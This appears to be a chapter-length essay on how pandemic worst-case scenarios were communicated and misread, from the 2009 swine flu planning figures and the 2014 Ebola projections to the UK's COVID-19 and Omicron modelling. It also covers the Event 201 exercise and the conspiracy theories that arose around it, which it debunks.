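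The Department of Health defended the exercise in its evidence to Hine's *Independent Review of the Swine Flu Response*. It explained that the worst case would have overwhelmed the health service, and that this had prompted hospitals and ambulance services to plan for a surge in patients. The department thought these plans had strengthened the service and already helped it through ordinary winter pressure. This is plausible, but the department was assessing its own work and gave no measurement of the benefit.

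### What the money bought

Preparing for a pandemic and responding to this one cost about £1.24 billion, according to figures in Hine's review. That included two doses of vaccine for everyone in the population, which scientists thought necessary until trials in October 2009 showed that one was enough. Baxter, one of the two suppliers, had accepted a clause that let the government cancel, but GlaxoSmithKline had not, so the government had to negotiate its GlaxoSmithKline order down from 90 million doses to just under 35 million.

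On 11 May ministers chose to buy vaccine for everyone, and they confirmed the choice on 17 June, a month before Donaldson's briefing, so the 65,000 figure did not cause this purchase. They told Hine that with so little known about the virus, it was the only decision they felt comfortable making. Hine did not criticise them, and accepted the argument that the vaccine was an insurance policy against a very severe virus. But Hine found that ministers made their first decision before officials had set out all the options, and that it had been hard to switch from a plan built for a worse virus to a more proportionate response.

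Newspapers were less forgiving. In *Let down by the reality of swine flu*, Laurance, the Independent's health writer, asked how Donaldson would explain spending more than £1 billion on what might prove a minor threat. By then the official worst case was 1,000 deaths. A later article in the same paper, *Billions wasted on swine flu pandemic that never came*, compared a possible global toll of 7.5 million with at most 14,000 deaths, and called the larger number a prediction.

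### Advice from the inquiries

Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective" overall, but recommended that the government reconsider the phrase "reasonable worst case", which people took to describe something fairly likely. Hine also wanted ministers to decide deliberately, early in a pandemic, whether to prepare for the worst, or to prepare for the most likely outcome and watch closely for change. The review's other advice was that scientists publish their best estimates regularly, so that no single set of figures would make news.

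The Commons committee reached similar conclusions in March 2011. According to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu* (2011), the committee found that the 65,000 figure had been useful to emergency responders but had led to sensationalised reporting, and suggested that the government should give the public a "most probable scenario". In Parliament that September, Miller argued that nobody in a responsible position could have withheld the figure, but that the coverage had left a sense that the government had exaggerated.

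The committee's remedy would not have worked at the July briefing, because nobody could calculate a most probable death toll without a count of mild cases. The Statistical Legacy Group dates the first reliable estimates of severity to early September. The group made the more practical proposal that experts describe what they think likely in words early in a pandemic, without precise numbers, and give figures once the data can support them.

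The government issued new planning assumptions on 3 September and 22 October, cutting the worst case to 19,000 deaths and then to 1,000. These cuts showed the public that the threat was milder than the earlier scenario. But each revision took several weeks to clear for release, and some were out of date by the time they appeared.

How much credibility the planners lost is uncertain. Hine thought the gap between the official numbers and the visibly mild disease could have damaged public trust, but found little public dissent and consistently high satisfaction with the information provided. People can be satisfied with leaflets and briefings without trusting the government's figures, so the polling does not refute Miller's impression of exaggeration.

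In the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), the government conceded that many people had taken "reasonable" in "reasonable worst case" to mean likely, because nobody had told them how unlikely the scenario was. It kept the term anyway, and British officials used it again during COVID-19.

### The World Health Organization's missing stand-down

The pandemic damaged the credibility of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. On 11 June 2009 it had declared a pandemic, the highest of its six alert phases. The phases measured how widely a virus had spread, not how many people it killed, but much of the public assumed that "pandemic" meant a deadly disease.

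Almost a year later, on 3 June 2010, the WHO faced two attacks. One was a report by the British MP Paul Flynn, published by a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of 47 countries separate from the European Union. In it, Flynn accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat, changing its definition of a pandemic and hiding its advisers' links with drug companies. According to Manufacturing Chemist's *WHO overrated seriousness of swine flu pandemic, says report*, the committee also found the agency "highly defensive" and unwilling to revise its view of the outbreak.

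The other attack was an investigation in the BMJ, the British medical journal, by its features editor and a reporter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. They reported that three scientists on a committee behind the WHO's 2004 advice to stockpile antiviral drugs had links to the drugs' makers, and that the WHO had not told the public about those links.

The WHO responded on 8 and 10 June. It said the pandemic was real and denied that it had changed the definition or that commercial interests had influenced its decisions, but it accepted that it should be more open about conflicts of interest.

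Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, and Jody Lanard, a physician who works with him, rejected the charge that the pandemic was fake but thought the WHO had made itself easy to accuse. In their view, it was right to warn the world in the spring of 2009, when nobody knew how deadly the virus was, but should then have announced that the pandemic had been mild so far and might still get worse. Instead, the WHO kept calling it "moderate". On the day of the attacks, it was still at its highest alert phase, although its own data seemed to fit the lower "post-peak" phase. The WHO's description did not match the mild pandemic people had lived through, and they became more willing to believe accusations they would once have dismissed.

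The American figures support the description of swine flu as "mild". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that it killed between 8,870 and 18,300 Americans in its first year. The agency put the average for seasonal flu at about 36,000 and the toll of the 1957 pandemic at 70,000. The WHO had some reason to be reluctant to use the word, though. Swine flu mostly spared the old and killed younger people, so more years of life were lost with each death. Straight Statistics cites an American study that put the years lost between those of an ordinary flu season and those of the 1968 pandemic.

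Sandman and Lanard's explanation accounts better for how the charges spread than for how they began. Flynn's colleagues tabled a motion and held a hearing months before June 2010. The second wave had barely ended in Europe when they did so, and few experts would have expected the WHO to relax. The BMJ's evidence concerned advice from 2004, and announcing that the virus was mild would not have answered it. Sandman and Lanard recognised this, and treated the WHO's secrecy about its advisers and its refusal to admit that it had altered some definitions as separate mistakes. They offered no survey of what people thought of the WHO before and after, so the collapse in credibility they describe is their reading of the press and professional opinion.

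British health officials lowered their worst case while the WHO held to its alert, which allows a rough comparison. The officials faced newspaper complaints about waste and some suspicion of exaggeration, but Hine's inquiry largely cleared them and nobody mounted a comparable campaign against their honesty. This is weak evidence that standing down limits the damage, because the two bodies had different jobs and only the WHO faced a serious accusation about conflicts of interest. The British case also suggests that lowering an estimate does not end criticism of the original one. Laurance knew that the worst case had fallen to 1,000 and still wanted Donaldson to account for the money.

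Standing down has its own risks. The WHO declared the pandemic over on 10 August 2010, and the virus came back to Britain that winter. Science in Parliament (2011) reports that it killed more people there than it had in 2009, and that swine flu patients occupied more than 200 intensive care beds at Christmas. An agency that had told people to forget about swine flu would have looked foolish. The statement that Sandman and Lanard wanted, that the pandemic had been mild so far but might not be over, would have held up.

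In 2011 an international committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the WHO's conduct and found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the agency's decisions. But it criticised the WHO for having no consistent way to describe severity, and for failing to admit that some of the criticism was legitimate, a failure it thought had fed the suspicion. These findings support much of Sandman and Lanard's diagnosis.

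### 1.4 million cases of Ebola

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick with it or have died of it. By the end of August 2014 West African countries had reported 3,685 cases, and the number of cases in Liberia was doubling every 15 to 20 days. On 23 September the CDC released a projection by Martin Meltzer and colleagues, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2014).

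Their model followed people from infection to recovery or death. It assumed that patients in treatment units, or safely isolated elsewhere, infected few others, and that patients at home without isolation infected many. If nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 8,000 reported cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. That is a 69-fold increase in 112 days, or a doubling about every 18 days. The modellers also believed that many cases went unreported, and estimated that the true number was 2.5 times the reported one:

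550,000 × 2.5 = 1,375,000

The 1.4 million in the headlines was a projection of what would happen with no additional interventions and no change in how communities behaved, for example in how they buried the dead.

The same paper projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70 per cent of patients were in treatment units, or in other places where they were unlikely to infect anyone, and the dead were buried safely. Each 30-day delay in reaching 70 per cent would roughly triple peak daily cases. The modellers added that the higher projections became very unlikely as governments carried out the measures they had already promised. Tom Frieden, the CDC's director, told reporters that he expected the response to prevent the worst case, though it could still happen.

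The epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The projection covered only Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had about 24,800 of the cases, and its figure of 1.4 million was 56 times that number. A fairer comparison uses the projection of reported cases, which was 22 times too high. The question is how much of the difference arose because the projection was conditional on no additional interventions or changes in community behavior.

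Foreign help explains some of the gap between the Ebola projection and the outcome. Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated in *Measuring the Impact of Ebola Control Measures in Sierra Leone* (2015) that the extra treatment beds there had prevented about 57,000 cases by early February 2015. In Liberia, however, cases were falling before most of the American treatment units opened, and the New York Times reported in April 2015 that the 11 units built by the US military had treated 28 Ebola patients in total. Local and international organisations were already treating and burying people more safely, and many communities had begun isolating the sick and changing their funerals. The projection had assumed no such changes, but much of what changed was not the foreign help it seemed to call for.

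Modellers criticised the long projection because it assumed four months of unchanged behaviour, and people who see their neighbours dying usually change what they do. Exponential growth also turns a small error in the doubling time into a huge error in the projected number of cases. *Avoidable Errors in the Modelling of Outbreaks of Emerging Pathogens* (King et al., 2015) showed that fitting a simple model to the running total of cases, a common practice in Ebola modelling, could produce forecasts that were both wrong and far too confident. Shorter projections were more accurate. A WHO team expected just over 20,000 cases by 2 November 2014, and about 13,000 were reported.

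The CDC defended the model as a tool for decisions. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer and colleagues, 2016) argued that comparing the epidemic with and without intervention had helped officials decide to expand the response quickly, but admitted that the model's assumptions had been difficult to communicate. The claim about influence is hard to test. President Obama announced the American deployment on 16 September, a week before the projection was published, so publication cannot have prompted that decision, although officials may have seen the estimates earlier.

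## COVID-19 modelling in Britain

British officials were still using the phrase "reasonable worst case" when the COVID-19 pandemic began. During the swine flu pandemic, the phrase had helped turn a planning figure of 65,000 deaths into a supposed forecast. In February 2020 it may have had the opposite effect, as the people who could intervene were slow to take seriously a scenario that described roughly what would happen if they did not.

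### The lost month

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its second report in November 2025. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the findings, Hallett said all four UK governments knew early in 2020 that up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus in the reasonable worst case. She said they also learned that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts could not cope with a pandemic. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month".

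If about 1 per cent of infected people died, which was close to what modellers then assumed, the scenario implied

67,000,000 × 0.80 × 0.01 = 536,000

deaths. The swine flu planners had reached their highest toll by multiplying one pessimistic number by another. The 80 per cent needed much less pessimism. A standard equation gives the share of a population, z, that an epidemic eventually infects if nobody does anything to slow it:

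z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

R is the average number of people each infected person infects at the start of an epidemic. Most estimates in February 2020 put R between 2 and 3. z is 0.80 if R is 2, and 0.89 if R is 2.5. The equation assumes that people keep meeting as usual while their neighbours fall ill, which they seldom do, as the Ebola modellers had found. An 80 per cent infection rate was therefore never the most likely outcome. But hospitals could not have coped with even a quarter as many infections, and that many were likely unless governments or the public changed course.

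The words "worst case" suggest that several things have to go wrong. This one required only that the governments reading the scenario did not act. An official who took the label to mean "improbable" would have made the mistake Sandman described, of noticing that an outcome is unlikely and overlooking how severe it would be. The evidence that officials made this mistake is indirect. Hallett blames a failure to appreciate the danger and misleading assurances that the country was well prepared, but does not single out the label.

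Hallett estimates that a lockdown one week earlier than 23 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. That number comes from a model, so it depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. Hallett thinks that earlier and milder restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary, and does not argue for lockdowns in general.

Officials had a pandemic strategy from 2011, but it was for influenza. Hallett (2024) found in the inquiry's *Module 1 report* that the government virtually abandoned the strategy when it first encountered the virus.

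### 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020 Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced a second lockdown for England. At the same press conference Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a graph of daily deaths over the coming winter with four curves, the highest of which rose above 4,000. The first wave had peaked at about 1,000 a day in April. The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) include a warning in capital letters that the curves are scenarios and not predictions or forecasts. Small print dates the work to the week beginning 9 October.

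The curves came from SPI-M-O, the emergency form of the pandemic modelling committee. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) explains that four academic groups produced them between 9 and 19 October as a first step towards a new reasonable worst case. The groups assumed that R started between 1.3 and 1.5 and that winter would raise transmission by about 10 per cent. They left out the tiers, the local restrictions that England introduced on 14 October. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial College group, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that a reasonable worst case is meant to be pessimistic.

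Two days after the press conference, Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, compared the curves with the deaths that had already occurred. Without access to the data, they used software to read values off the graph for 1 November, when deaths were averaging just over 200 a day. Reaction's *What’s all the fuss about?* reported how high the three lower curves went.

| Modelling group | Peak deaths a day | Deaths implied for 1 November |
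|---|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | more than 4,000 | about 1,000 |
| Imperial College London | 2,700 | about 486 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 2,000 | about 266 |
| Warwick | 1,900 | about 234 |

Nobody can say whether the December peaks were too high, because they assumed no lockdown and one was imposed. The values for 1 November are a fairer test because people who die of COVID-19 usually do so about three weeks after infection, so most of those who died that day had caught the virus before the tiers began. New restrictions therefore cannot explain why the highest curve was already five times too high. Two of the other curves were close to the actual figure.

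The Cambridge group had also lowered its own short-term estimates, so the curve shown to the public was out of date. On 12 October it projected 588 deaths for 30 October, and on 21 October it projected 324 for 31 October. By 28 October, three days before the press conference, it expected 241 on 5 November.

Members of Parliament questioned Vallance on 3 November, the day before they voted on the lockdown (transcript in Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). Graham Stringer, an MP on the committee, said that most people would remember 4,000 deaths a day whatever the caveats. Vallance replied that he had presented the graph as an old scenario, less reliable than the committee's six-week projections, and "if it did not come across, I regret that". Another MP asked whether Parliament should treat the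 highest curve as discredited. Vallance thought that unfair because the curve was a scenario built on assumptions. That defence works for the December peak, but not for the earlier part of the curve, which had already proved wrong by the time of the hearing.

Vallance based his case for the lockdown on the six-week projections. These suggested that, without new measures, hospital admissions would pass their spring peak in late November and deaths might match their spring peak in mid-December. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he had never used projections beyond six weeks to advise ministers, and Vallance added that the prime minister had seen the longer-range graph. MPs wondered why a graph that Whitty thought too unreliable for ministers was suitable to show the public. One of them pointed out that the health service had coped with about 1,000 deaths a day in April, so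 the difference between 1,000 and 4,000 mattered to the decision.

On 5 November the statistics regulator intervened. Ed Humpherson, in *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*, a letter to Vallance, warned of the "potential to confuse the public and undermine confidence in the statistics". Humpherson set out a standard for all four governments:

- When they use data in a briefing, they should publish the data or its sources alongside.
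- When they refer to a model in public, they should publish its results, methods and main assumptions at the same time.
- When they justify an important decision by figures, they should make the underlying data available.

According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, the press conference fell short because the government published the slides' sources three days late and the prime minister cited the reasonable worst case when nobody outside government could see its assumptions. Vallance (2020), in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, agreed the next day that timely publication mattered. He noted that his advisers had already published more than 400 documents and that his office did not own all the data.

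That week officials also had to correct two other slides of six-week projections because, according to BBC News' *Covid*, they had drawn the upper limit of the range too high. The limit for deaths on 8 December fell from 1,500 a day to 1,010, and the limit for hospital admissions from 9,000 to 6,200. The central projection did not change, and the government said the error did not affect its conclusions. But the first version had shown that deaths might exceed April's level by half, and the corrected one that they might just reach it. The statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter, who had not objected to the lockdown, called the 4,000 graph frightening and said he was "very unimpressed".

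The government's official worst case was proving too mild while MPs argued about a scenario that was too severe. In July 2020 the modellers had agreed three variants of a bad winter. SPI-M-O's *Update on planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020) shows that these assumed later restrictions would cut contact between households to 25, 35 or 50 per cent of normal. Officials adopted the 50 per cent variant, in which deaths peaked at about 800 a day. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020), dated 21 October, warned that England was already exceeding it on infections, hospital admissions and deaths. At the press conference ten days later, the government showed the public an outdated graph instead of reporting that events had overtaken its worst case. In January 2021, after the more infectious Alpha variant had spread, Britain averaged more than 1,200 deaths a day at the peak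 of the wave.

### Omicron

Scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in late November 2021. By mid-December, infections in Britain were doubling about every two days. England had just adopted "Plan B", fairly light measures that included working from home, and ministers had to decide whether to go further before Christmas.

SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) gave ranges for what might happen in England. If the government kept to Plan B, deaths would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day and hospital admissions at 3,000 to 10,000 a day. If it returned to rules like those of spring 2021, deaths would peak at 200 to 3,000 a day, depending on how strict the rules were. SPI-M-O wrote above its table of these figures that they were not forecasts or predictions.

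The government kept to Plan B. Deaths peaked at about 285 a day, less than half the lowest figure in the modelled range and about a twentieth of the highest. Because ministers had followed the policy the scenario assumed, a lockdown could not explain the gap.

Much of the argument since has been about how severe the modellers assumed Omicron to be. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) describes the assumptions of the two modelling groups. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine assumed that Omicron was as dangerous as Delta, the previous variant, in people with the same immunity. Warwick tried four levels of severity, at 100, 50, 20 and 10 per cent. At 100 per cent, it assumed that a booster was 85 per cent effective against severe disease from Omicron, compared with 96 per cent for Delta. Of every 100 people who would have become severely ill without a vaccine,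 15 still would, instead of 4. At 50 per cent severity the number was 7.5, and at 20 per cent it was 3. The published table used Warwick's results for 20 to 50 per cent, leaving out the mildest and most severe levels.

The modellers had reason not to rely on mildness. When infections double every two days, a variant that puts a tenth as many infected people in hospital reaches the same number of admissions less than a week later, after 3.3 more doublings. Even at 20 per cent severity, Warwick's model projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day. Firm evidence on severity was also still weeks away. SPI-M-O had seen early estimates from South Africa, Scotland and England but thought it extremely difficult to draw precise conclusions from them (*Consensus statement on COVID-19, 22 December 2021*, 2021). A later paper by the modellers, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), attributed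 the low death rate among care home residents to both a milder virus and effective vaccines.

Graham Medley, who chaired the committee, thought severity was only part of the explanation. He told MPs that the modellers had not known Omicron's generation time, the gap between one infection and the next, and had assumed it was the same as Delta's. It was in fact shorter. In a simplified example, if infections double every two days and people pass on the virus after five days on average, each person infects 2^2.5, or about 5.7, others. If the gap is three days, each person infects 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The two viruses spread equally fast at first, but the second runs out of people to infect much sooner and peaks lower.

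People also changed their behaviour around 15 December, on a scale that Medley compared to a lockdown. The models had allowed only for the changes seen when the government imposed similar rules before. The committee had warned that voluntary caution could make a big difference, but the published range did not show how big.

### Medley and Nelson

On 18 December Fraser Nelson, the editor of the *Spectator*, asked Medley on Twitter why the scenarios were all bleak. When Nelson asked whether the committee modelled only bad outcomes, Medley replied, "We model what we are asked to model." Critics took this as an admission that ministers had ordered frightening numbers. The sociologist Robert Dingwall said it revealed a fundamental problem of scientific ethics.

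MPs took up the exchange on 2 March 2022 (Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022). Medley called Dingwall's charge unfair. He said the modellers were unpaid academics who could model whatever they liked, but they discussed with officials which questions would be useful, because a model of something no decision-maker cared about would be pointless. If ministers were most interested in hospital admissions, for instance, the models had to include them. Medley said that his greatest fear as chair was the government asking, "Why didn't you tell us it could be that bad?"

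This is a good answer to the accusation that modellers took orders, but it also confirms a milder version of the complaint. Greg Clark, who chaired the parliamentary committee, observed that a modeller who fears underestimating a disaster more than exaggerating one will lean towards pessimism. Medley accepted that outcomes that would call for a decision naturally attract more interest. This focus is sensible when a small group has two weeks to advise a government, but a newspaper reader who sees only those outcomes gets a distorted idea of what is likely unless somebody explains how the modellers chose them.

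Medley's other defence was that the committee's job was to set out a range of possibilities, whose worst case would always look worse than reality. He hoped the best case would look better than reality, and admitted that "in this case it did not". That failure is the most serious fault in the December scenarios. A single worst case doesn't indicate how good things might be, but most readers will assume that the truth probably lies within a range of 600 to 6,000. The government's scientific advisers went further on 16 December. The *SAGE 99 Minute*, the record of a meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), says the modelling indicated a peak of "at least 3,000" daily admissions without further measures. This minimum was effectively a forecast, and admissions in England never reached it.

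Clark pressed Medley on why the committee gave no probabilities. Clark said ministers had to decide, and if the experts would not estimate which scenario was likely, people who knew less would have to guess. Medley answered that the experts' guesses might be only 10 per cent better than anyone else's, and that officials would fix on any scenario the experts singled out and forget the uncertainty. The modellers had named a most likely scenario one September and got it wrong. Camilla Holten-Møller, who led Denmark's modelling group, told the MPs that her group had also tried it once, had been wrong, and would rather not do it again.

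Medley gave three sources of uncertainty: the biology of the virus, government policy and public behaviour. The committee had already dealt with policy by giving a separate range for each set of rules. Medley agreed that, given time, the modellers could have asked experts to put probabilities on the biology. Behaviour was the only source they really could not put probabilities on, though the Danish modellers had tried to include how people respond to a rising wave. The committee did give probabilities for the near future. On 15 December it said that England was "highly likely", which it defined as 80 to 90 per cent, to have between 1,000 and 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year. Admissions were around 2,000 a day by then, so the forecast did well.

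Humpherson told the same hearing that his office did not judge how well a model predicted, but did expect modellers to be as open as statisticians, because the public sees both kinds of number in the same way. He mentioned an official estimate of 200,000 Omicron infections a day, which the government had announced without the reasoning behind it. Spiegelhalter had called the estimate "number theatre". Officials released the reasoning after the regulator asked for it.

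Scientists had repeatedly named a variant that could escape immunity as the biggest strategic risk, but the governments had no detailed plan for one. Hallett's inquiry judged that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or the vaccines less effective. The modellers' critics, who treated Omicron as a false alarm, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Ministers could reasonably have decided against a lockdown and still deserved criticism for being unprepared.

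### One scenario or several

In *Science and Policy in Extremis* (2021), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, examined SAGE's minutes for the first months of the pandemic and criticised its use of the reasonable worst case. Birch argued that SAGE's main mistake was relying too heavily on one set of worst-case planning assumptions, rather than backing a particular strategy or being too relaxed about the danger. Birch wanted to keep worst-case thinking in emergency planning but give it a narrower role.

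Hallett found that governments had failed to act on the worst case, and Birch that their advisers had relied on it too much. Both can be right, because officials who plan around a single enormous wave will ask how hospitals and mortuaries would cope with it and may never ask whether they could prevent it. That would explain how four governments could know the 80 per cent figure and still have no plan for a lockdown.

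Richard Bradley and Joe Roussos, in *Following the Science* (2021), objected to the reasonable worst case as a basis for choosing policy. They argued that it discards information that decision-makers need and gives them no coherent way to compare options. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a severe epidemic that would kill 400,000 people and a 90 per cent chance of a moderate one that would kill 100,000. Field hospitals would save 60,000 lives in the severe epidemic and none in the moderate one, when ordinary hospitals could cope. Contact tracing would save 20,000 in the severe epidemic, which would overwhelm it, and 50,000 in the moderate one. A government that looks only at the worst case will choose the field hospitals. On average, though, they save

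0.1 × 60,000 = 6,000

lives, and contact tracing saves

(0.1 × 20,000) + (0.9 × 50,000) = 47,000.

The invented numbers favour the argument, and a government might still want some field hospitals as insurance, but nobody could have this discussion with only the worst case.

Bradley and Roussos also complained that the government had no comprehensive assessment of what its policies would do. Stringer had made a similar point to Vallance in November 2020, asking why the public saw numbers for deaths from the virus but none for the harm done by restrictions. Vallance replied that combining the two was a job for the Cabinet Office and that he could not publish its economic analysis.

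A single worst case is still useful when planners need one demanding number, such as how much protective equipment to store. British planners acknowledged its limits in the official scenario for the winter of 2020, which *The Spectator* obtained and published. The text tells planners to be flexible and "conscious of the limitations of relying on a single scenario". The government still relied on a single scenario, and England had exceeded it by October.

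The inquiry adopted much of this criticism. Hallett's first report, in July 2024, recommended that the four governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, covering prevention as well as response. *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025) listed planning for multiple scenarios among the main lessons for a future pandemic and extended it to decisions made during the emergency.

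Events in December 2021 suggest that publishing a range does not by itself prevent misreading. The modellers published several scenarios, each with a range, but Medley said that the media had still picked out the worst and the public had treated it as a prediction. The ranges gave no indication of likelihood. The government's standard note on its worst cases, published with SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 21 October 2020* (2021), includes the warning that "no likelihood is attached to these scenarios". This protects the modellers from a charge of false precision, but it gives an auditor no probability to check.

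The UK government replied to the inquiry's second report in March 2026, and its 2026 risk register still uses a reasonable worst case to describe a pandemic. The register does give a likelihood, which the COVID-19 scenarios never did.

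## Event 201 and other pandemic exercises

Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in New York on 18 October 2019, used an invented coronavirus so that business leaders and officials could talk through a response. About two months later, doctors in China began to see patients with a real one. The organisers drew complaints because their scenario was so close to what happened, unlike the COVID-19 modellers, who were criticised because the real numbers fell below their worst-case figures.

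### Inside the exercise

The Center for Health Security, a research group at Johns Hopkins University, ran Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. According to the Center's web page, *Event 201*, the world has about 200 epidemics a year, and the exercise was named for the one that would become a severe pandemic.

Event 201 was a tabletop exercise that lasted three and a half hours. The Center's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) lists the fifteen players, who took part in their real or former professional roles. They included George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency; Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA; and managers from Lufthansa, UPS and Johnson & Johnson. The Center's staff briefed them, showed them invented news broadcasts and asked what governments and companies should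 do about medical supplies, travel and trade, finance and public communication. Nearly 130 invited guests attended, and anyone could watch a livestream.

In the scenario, a disease called CAPS starts on pig farms in Brazil, spreads through the crowded poor districts of South American megacities, and travels by air to Portugal, the United States and China. Cases double every week in the early months. After 18 months 65 million people are dead, and the pandemic is slowing only because the virus is running out of people to infect. Adalja and Warmbrod (2019), in *CAPS*, the medical fact sheet, assumed that each infected person infects 1.74 others on average, that half of all patients need hospital treatment and that about 14 per cent of those die. That gives a fatality rate of

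0.50 × 0.14 = 0.07

or 7 per cent, so 65 million deaths implies about 930 million cases, or one person in eight. The death toll came from the Center's own model, and the players did not estimate it.

Eric Toner, who led Event 201, described the Center's exercises as "primarily educational tools" in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*. Event 201 did not test any particular organisation's plans. Toner wanted leaders to see that a severe pandemic could disrupt a country as much as a national security crisis. An exercise with that purpose has to be vivid and public, which also makes it easy to clip and share later.

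The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners published seven recommendations on 17 January. They wanted governments to agree in advance how to use companies' logistics and communications, enlarge international stockpiles, and fund more vaccine manufacturing capacity. They also urged countries to keep travel and trade going, businesses to campaign for better preparation, and international lenders to make emergency money easier to use. In the full text of the last recommendation, on fighting misinformation, they asked media companies to make sure that false messages "are suppressed". People who already distrusted the organisers could read that as a plan to silence critics.

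### From a prediction to a plot

On 24 January 2020 the American conspiracy website InfoWars ran a headline saying that the Gates Foundation and others had "predicted up to 65 million deaths via coronavirus". Below it, the site added that the foundation had funded a group that owned a patent on the virus and was paying for vaccine research. The article thus both claimed that planners had forecast the pandemic and hinted that they stood to gain from it.

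The patent was real but had nothing to do with the new virus. FactCheck.org's *New Coronavirus Wasn't 'Predicted' In Simulation* (2020) traced the patent to the Pirbright Institute, a British livestock laboratory that had weakened a chicken coronavirus to make a possible vaccine for the birds. Pirbright received Gates money but said the money had not paid for this work.

By April 2020 people were suggesting that the organisers had secret knowledge. *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, answered readers who asked whether the exercise had really taken place, why the media had said so little about it, and whether the timing was a coincidence. Among major British outlets, only the Telegraph seems to have reported on it in 2019. Most people probably first heard of Event 201 when a real coronavirus was already spreading, many of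 them from someone accusing its organisers.

Sympathetic readers also read the number as a forecast. *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model*, an article in the American science magazine Nautilus, called the 65 million "an estimate from a panel of health, security, and economic experts". The writer thought the figure was likely far too high, but still offered it as a reason to accept closed restaurants and nursing homes.

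Event 201 would have been a poor forecast of COVID-19. Countries had reported about 4 million COVID-19 deaths after 18 months, a sixteenth of the scenario's toll, although many deaths went uncounted. The real virus spread faster than CAPS and killed about 1 per cent of the people it infected. CAPS killed 7 per cent, but that is a share of cases rather than infections, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. The scenario ruled out a vaccine in the first year, but Britain approved one in December 2020. CAPS also reached China by plane from the other side of the world, whereas COVID-19 was first detected in China.

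Any specialist could have come up with the resemblances. CAPS came from bats and spread through people with mild symptoms, and the Center had modelled it largely on SARS, the coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002. David Hamer, an infectious disease specialist at Boston University, told FactCheck.org that viruses like SARS suit such exercises because they spread so easily. Nothing in the scenario required knowledge of what was about to happen in Wuhan. The hosts also recommended keeping travel and trade open, which is hard to explain if they were rehearsing lockdowns and border closures.

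### How often an exercise would match

Full Fact concluded that the timing was neither coincidence nor conspiracy, because scientists had good reasons to expect a pandemic and to pick a coronavirus. Those reasons explain the choice of virus, but it was a coincidence that the pandemic began two months after the exercise rather than two years after.

Event 201 was the Center's fourth exercise of this kind in about 18 years, after Dark Winter in 2001, Atlantic Storm in 2005 and Clade X in 2018. The three-month periods after the four exercises add up to one year, so a pandemic that began at a random moment in those 18 years had roughly a 6 per cent chance of beginning, by coincidence, within three months after one of them.

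Other universities, governments and armies hold pandemic exercises as well, and a match with any of them would have caused the same suspicion. If the world holds *n* suitable exercises a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the three months before a pandemic is

1 − e^(−n/4)

Suppose there are four well-publicised pandemic exercises a year and one of them uses a coronavirus. Then *n* is 1, and the chance is 22 per cent. If people would count any respiratory virus as a match, and three of the four exercises use one, *n* is 3 and the chance rises to 53 per cent. These rates are invented, but they are not unreasonably high.

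Pandemic exercises attract little attention when no matching disaster follows. In Clade X, held 17 months before Event 201, the players faced an engineered virus that combined parts of two real ones, and PreventionWeb's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* describes a catastrophic ending. No such virus appeared, so hardly anybody outside the field has heard of the exercise. The conspiracy theory depends on exercises being followed by the disasters they depict, which will always seem to happen if someone counts only the matches.

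### What a disclaimer can do

The Center replied to the rumours on 24 January, the day of the InfoWars headline, in *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020). It said that it had modelled a fictional pandemic and "explicitly stated that it was not a prediction". It also said that it was not now predicting 65 million deaths from the new virus, and that the inputs for the fictional virus were not similar to the real one.

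Part of this was hasty, because nobody had a reliable fatality rate for the new virus in late January and the Center could not have known how much the numbers would differ. It would have been safer to say that the exercise used a plausible relative of SARS, that the new virus was also related to SARS, and that its severity was still unknown.

The denial helped people who had misunderstood the exercise. FactCheck.org and Full Fact both quoted it at length, and a journalist who looked up the exercise would find it at once. But the denial could do little to counter the accusation of a plot, because people who had planned a pandemic would also deny it.

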